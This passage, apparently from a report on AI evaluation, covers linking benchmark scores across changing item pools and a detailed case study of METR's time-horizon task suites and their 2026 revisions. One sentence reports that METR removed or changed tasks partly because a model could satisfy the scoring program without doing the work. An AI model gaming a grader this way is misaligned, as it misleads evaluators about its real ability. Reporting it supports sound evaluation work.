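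It combines these orders with the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each model a positive strength. The chance that one model ranks above another on an item is

P(A above B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

This has the same form as the Rasch formula, with a rival model in place of the item. It can also compare models that never took the same item. If A ranks above B two times out of three, A is twice as strong as B. If B also ranks above C two times out of three, A is four times as strong as C and should rank above it 80% of the time.

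Ghosh and colleagues compared their rankings with the usual rankings by average score on four collections of benchmarks. The two methods put about 99% of pairs of models in the same order on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 94% on HELM, and 90% and 82% on two collections of tests with images. Their rankings remained accurate even after they deleted 95% of the results.

But they deleted results at random. In a real pool, new models mostly take new items, and a developer may skip the tests that its model would do badly on. If results are missing for such reasons, a few gaps can do more harm than many random ones.

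Keeping only the order also discards information that is useful for measuring progress. An item that every model passes does not help rank them, and the strengths show how models compare with each other but not how many problems they can solve. One model can also rank above another in each of two pools but below it in the merged pool, although Ghosh and colleagues found that this was not a problem in practice.

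An evaluation can still be repeated exactly after the pool expands. Every item has its own identifier, so anyone who lists the items used to produce a ranking has in effect published a fixed set.

### Products that disappear

Scores for commercial products are harder to link, because testers can't run new tasks on versions that companies have withdrawn. In *XBENCH*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a test meant to track products despite this. It tests AI agents on professional work, beginning with 50 recruitment tasks and 50 marketing tasks. They plan to estimate abilities from whatever combinations of product and task are available, using the same formula as Hofmann and colleagues. However, they mistakenly say that a high discrimination gives a gentler slope, when it gives a steeper one.

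Chen and colleagues had only one round of their own results, from May 2025, so they tried the idea on OpenCompass, a leaderboard that changes its questions every one to three months. Raw scores from different rounds were not comparable. The estimated abilities showed steady growth, including a rapid rise in Google's Gemini models after October 2024. This growth is plausible, but the researchers had no independent measure of progress to check it against.

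To connect the rounds, the estimates also need questions that appear in both or products that took both. Both links are unreliable for agents that use the internet. A recruitment task may get harder because a web page has vanished, and a company may update a product without changing its name. If a product's score on old tasks drops by five points, the tester can't tell from that score alone whether the product or the web has changed. Saving copies of the web pages would help, but it would make the tasks less realistic.

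### When one scale is not enough

All the methods that use a single ability assume that a system which is better on one item is at least as likely to pass every other item. For language models this is often a fair approximation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier findings that a small number of abilities often explains performance across many tests. There may still be more than one ability, however. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three separate abilities in the answers of 192 models to 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. A change such as refusing more requests of every kind can raise a model's score on one safety benchmark and lower it on another.

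*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that even within one field, models differ systematically in which items favour them. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in their panel, where removing a model typically moved item difficulties 2.5 to 3.6 times as far as chance alone would explain under the Rasch model. ONEBench's rankings also depend on the topic. About 97% of pairs of models were in the same order on 1,000 random items as in the whole pool, compared with about 92% on 1,000 items from one topic.

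A new item that measures a different skill can therefore make a system look worse at the original skill. Suppose two systems both have an ability of 1 in arithmetic and take a test of ten items of difficulty 0. Each should get 73% right. The testers then add ten arithmetic problems that include a diagram, also of difficulty 0. The system that reads diagrams well still gets 73% overall. The other system gets only 27% of the new items right, so its average falls to 50% and its estimated ability falls from 1 to 0, although its arithmetic has not changed.

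Anchors don't prevent this, because they can stay stable while the new items measure something else. A better check is to estimate each system's ability separately from the old items and from the new ones. If, for many systems, the two estimates differ by much more than chance would explain, the testers should report two scores. Whether the diagram items belong in the test depends on the claim being tested, since they are fair evidence about a claim as broad as Jilk's but poor evidence about arithmetic.

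Testers could instead fit a statistical model with several abilities, as Habba and colleagues do. This needs more data and doesn't always help. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several abilities than with one per benchmark. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that an earlier method, which estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 models, fitted the data very badly.

### When anchors leak

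If anchor C in the earlier example leaks, this year's systems will do better on it for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose its difficulty on the new scale is −0.7 instead of 0.5. The three shifts are then 0.4, 0.4 and 1.6, with an average of 0.8. Using the average would make every new system look 0.4 more able than it is and place the new item at 1.9 instead of 1.5. The median shift is still 0.4, which is correct, but the median is reliable only while most of the anchors are sound. If B leaks in the same way, the median becomes 1.6.

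No statistical test can determine from the answers alone which anchors are sound. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, illustrate this with five items and two groups of equal average ability. Three items work the same way for both groups, and the other two are 0.6 and 0.8 units easier for the second group. If a tester uses only the 0.8-unit item as an anchor, the second group appears 0.8 units more able than it is, and the three sound items appear 0.8 units harder for it than they are. This wrong description predicts exactly the same answers as the right one, so choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the data, such as that most items are sound.

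The choice of anchor also matters in practice. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups of students on a 13-item exam. With one choice of anchor, almost every other item seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) chooses anchors from the data, taking the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varies least across languages. This method can remove a few odd items, but it will keep leaked anchors if most of them have leaked to a similar extent.

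A leaked item is hard to detect when few test-takers answer it. In one set of student data that *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) examines, a typical item got about five answers in each period. Its success rate would have had to jump from 50% to 92% between periods for a statistical test to detect the change. An AI benchmark that gets a few new systems a month has much the same problem.

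Unlike examiners of people, AI testers can keep copies of older models whose training ended before anyone wrote the anchors, and run them on each batch of new items. These models can't have learned the anchors' answers, so their results link the new items to the old scale even if newer systems have seen every anchor. The testers can then measure a newer system on the new items alone. Wang and colleagues' fixed panel could serve this purpose. The link weakens as the new items get harder, though, because testers can't tell which items are hardest from a model that fails them all.

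### How many systems a scale needs

The reliability of an item's difficulty estimate depends on the set of models used to produce it. For the six benchmarks in Habba and colleagues' experiment, predictions were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at roughly 100. For MMLU's subjects, 25 were enough. Wang and colleagues used only nine models but had each one answer every item 40 times. Repetition reduces the effect of chance on each model's results, but it doesn't show whether the same items would be hard for other models.

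The systems also have to differ in ability. If 100 models all pass an item, we learn only that its difficulty is well below their level. The systems should come from different developers too, because 100 versions of one model share most of their strengths and weaknesses.

These requirements are hardest to meet for items at the frontier of ability. When a test maker adds an item that only two systems can ever solve, results from hundreds of weaker systems add almost nothing to the estimate of its difficulty. Those two systems may also be the ones the test is meant to compare. If one passes and the other fails, the result may reflect a real difference in ability or a quirk of the item, and the test maker can't tell which until more systems reach that level. In the meantime, the test maker can publish wide margins of error for both the item and the systems, and keep the systems' exact answers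 for later calibration.

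## A case in numbers: METR's growing task suite

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tests AI agents on software tasks and expresses their results as an amount of human working time. It changed its set of tasks in January 2026 and again in November, and after the first change it published new estimates for some models it had already evaluated. Outside researchers have also reanalysed the data. The case therefore shows fairly directly which conclusions depend on the choice of tasks.

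### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR pays professionals to attempt each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. If METR has no usable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. A research note that METR published in March 2026 gives the curve it fits to each model's results:

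P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its curve was shallow, so its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes.

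The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The model also doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

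The formula resembles the Rasch model, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans instead of estimating it from the models' answers. This suits an evolving set because METR can place a new task on the scale without anchor items or old models. However, the method assumes that an hour of human work is about as hard for an AI in the new tasks as in the old ones.

### The January 2026 revision

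The original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228. About 100 of the original tasks stayed unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR changed or removed tasks mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily satisfy the scoring program without doing the work.

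METR's table of leading models gives both estimates for seven of them:

| Model | First version (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

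The seven models stayed in the same order, but the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so progress looked faster. The time the leading horizon takes to double fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023. The horizon grows about 4.6-fold a year at the old rate and about 6.9-fold at the new one. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, it would reach a month of human work (about 167 hours) in about 27 months at the old rate and 21 months at the new one.

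The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both versions. But METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning the models, so the early part of the trend line could not change.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and calls this a natural result of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". It considers the new suite better overall, and thinks the improvement justifies a slight change in the quantity being estimated. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is weak reassurance, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, but most of the tasks in version 1.1 were also in the first version.

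### Effects of the software and the curve fitting

METR also replaced Vivaria, its own testing software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models on both suites with both programs, which helps to separate the two changes. The table shows the horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
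|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The software made almost no difference on the new suite, but on the old suite GPT-4o and o3 passed significantly more often with Vivaria. How much of a change seems due to the software therefore depends on the suite used for the comparison. Most of GPT-4o's drop seems to come from the software if the programs are compared on the old suite, but from the tasks if they are compared on the new one. METR concludes that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes overall. The results for o3 support this, because the new tasks raised its horizon with either program.

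In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The old procedure included a penalty that made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Because no task or answer had changed, users could not have learned of the correction from a version number that covered only the tasks.

### Linking the two versions

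Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested whether the revision had multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor, which would let anyone convert old results into new ones. Costa plotted seven models' new horizons against their old ones on a logarithmic scale, where a slope of 1 would mean that one factor is enough. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), and it stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa left out one model at a time.

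At a slope of 1.206, a tenfold gap between two models on the old suite becomes a sixteenfold gap on the new one. The same stretch would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, close to METR's 131, so stretching the scale is enough to explain most of the apparent acceleration. This calculation relies on largely the same estimates as METR's trend, so it is not separate confirmation that the trend is faster. The January figures in the table above give a slightly steeper slope, about 1.26. METR's correction in March may account for the difference.

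Costa compared the academic tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro in the same way, using six models that had taken both. The slope was 0.976 on the log-odds scale, close to a simple shift, but 1.312 on the raw percentages and 1.984 on the logarithm of the percentages. The slopes differ because percentages bunch up near 100%. If a harder test lowers every system's log odds by 1, a system that scored 80% on the old test scores about 60% on the new one, and a system that scored 90% scores about 77%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to 17. MMLU-Pro also changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so even a perfect fit would not prove that the two tests measure the same thing.

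Both comparisons include so few models that they have an 80% chance of detecting a departure from a slope of 1 only if the departure is at least about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure, with the same noise and spread of scores, would take about 31 shared models for METR's versions and 23 for MMLU. METR had estimated horizons for 33 models on its first suite but reran only 14, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Fewer than 31 would probably have been enough if METR had chosen models spread evenly over the range of ability. None of the seven models in the table has a horizon between 9 and 56 minutes.

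Costa also found little outside evidence to check METR's results against. In an audit sample of 62 AI systems, 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results came from METR's version 1.1. Those 52 share tasks and fitting choices, so an error in either could affect many of them at once.

### When the tasks were no longer long enough

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. The January revision of the suite helped, lowering the upper limit of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

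The larger suite was already too easy to measure the next model, Opus 4.6, precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 12-hour horizon for the model, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite was nearly saturated. No task took more than 30 hours, so the interval's upper limit was more than twice the length of the longest task.

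Near this limit, the estimate depends on factors that have little to do with long tasks, such as failures on very short ones. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Results on much longer tasks would have constrained that end of the curve, but the suite had no such tasks.

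A few tasks could also change the result a great deal. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine learning research tasks, and METR suspects that it mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. Leakage could also cause such a drop, but METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

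Most of the information comes from having more tasks, so running the existing ones more often would not have helped much. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that a model's repeated attempts at one task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

Testers also cannot safely infer how agents would do on long tasks from how they fail on short ones. METR's curves cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail per hour as it gets further into a task, though some analysts had read them as evidence of this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose an agent fails half of all tasks at a steady 10% per hour and the other half at a steady 50%. It would pass 70% of one-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour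 tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall from 30% in the first hour to about 12% per hour between the fourth and eighth hours, although it is constant within every task.

Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models on an artificial task whose steps a program could check. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. The largest cause was the longer lists in the prompt. So the first hour of an eight-hour task may be harder than a one-hour task.

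### Human time as a measure of difficulty

To fit its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates but never fall, and fitted it to the models' results. The fitted curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On all 12 of their measures, their versions predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than a standard straight-line fit.

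In the flat region, a task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the January revision, GPT-4's horizon fell 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Both values are in the flat region, so the fall may reflect little difference in the tasks GPT-4 could do.

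Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these scores nearly match the horizons on METR's plot, and do so more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. So METR's plot seems to be a good record of relative ability, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

The human times are uncertain. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Several of the longest tasks in a suite are likely to have overestimated lengths, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. With a rough correction, METR lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but it considers the size of this effect very uncertain.

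ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how this uncertainty affects the trend. The confidence intervals for horizons widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the doubling time stays the same.

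An error in the recorded times that grows with task length would affect the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Suppose tasks recorded as 4 minutes really took 4 minutes, but tasks recorded as 8 hours really took 16. Going from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would then take about 7.9 doublings instead of 6.9, and the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than the estimate.

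### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published an update with a larger task suite. Some of the new tasks would probably take people much longer than the original ones, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

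*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. This roughly fits the earlier estimates. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, the horizon at that pace would be about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. But Opus 4.6's horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, so the agreement doesn't prove much.

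A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, compared with 131 in January. This drop isn't enough to conclude that progress sped up, because both the tasks and the models changed between the two estimates. The January revision alone had shortened the doubling time by 34 days. Nguyen and Fithian had also warned in October that the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is might change for longer tasks. If tasks of 20 and 60 hours were about equally hard for an AI, a small gain in ability could raise the horizon from 20 hours to 60.

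The tasks that need judgment are harder to score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but METR needs people to decide whether an evaluation is worth running, which is slower and depends on who does the rating. As long as no model produces a useful design, counting useful designs can distinguish between models no better than a saturated test can.

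### What survived the changes, and what a frozen suite would have shown

The new tasks and the re-analyses changed neither the finding of rapid exponential growth nor the order of the seven models in January. A measure of reliability also hardly changed between suites. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the horizon at which four attempts all succeed was shorter than the single-attempt horizon by a factor of 2.33 on the first suite and 2.39 on the second. These results are weaker evidence than a replication on entirely new tasks would be, because the first two suites share 155 tasks.

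Individual horizons and the exact pace of growth depended much more on the items. The revision more than halved one estimate and raised another by half, and leaving out the public tasks took almost five hours off Opus 4.6's horizon. The choice of suite shifted the forecast date for AI managing a month of human work by about half a year. METR has published the data for the first two versions, so researchers could estimate how much of these differences came from the new tasks by recalculating the horizons on only the unchanged tasks.

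If METR had frozen its suite in March 2025, every later model would have faced the same tasks. The plot would still have shown exponential growth, with a doubling time since 2023 nearer to 165 days than to 131. The suite would also have kept the 15 tasks that METR later removed and the flaws in those it later repaired. With only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, it would have become unreliable even earlier than version 1.1 did. GPT-6 Astra would probably have solved close to 100% of the tasks, and its estimated horizon would have depended on a few odd failures. The frozen suite could have shown that GPT-6 Astra was far better than GPT-4, but hardly whether it was better than models released a few months before it.
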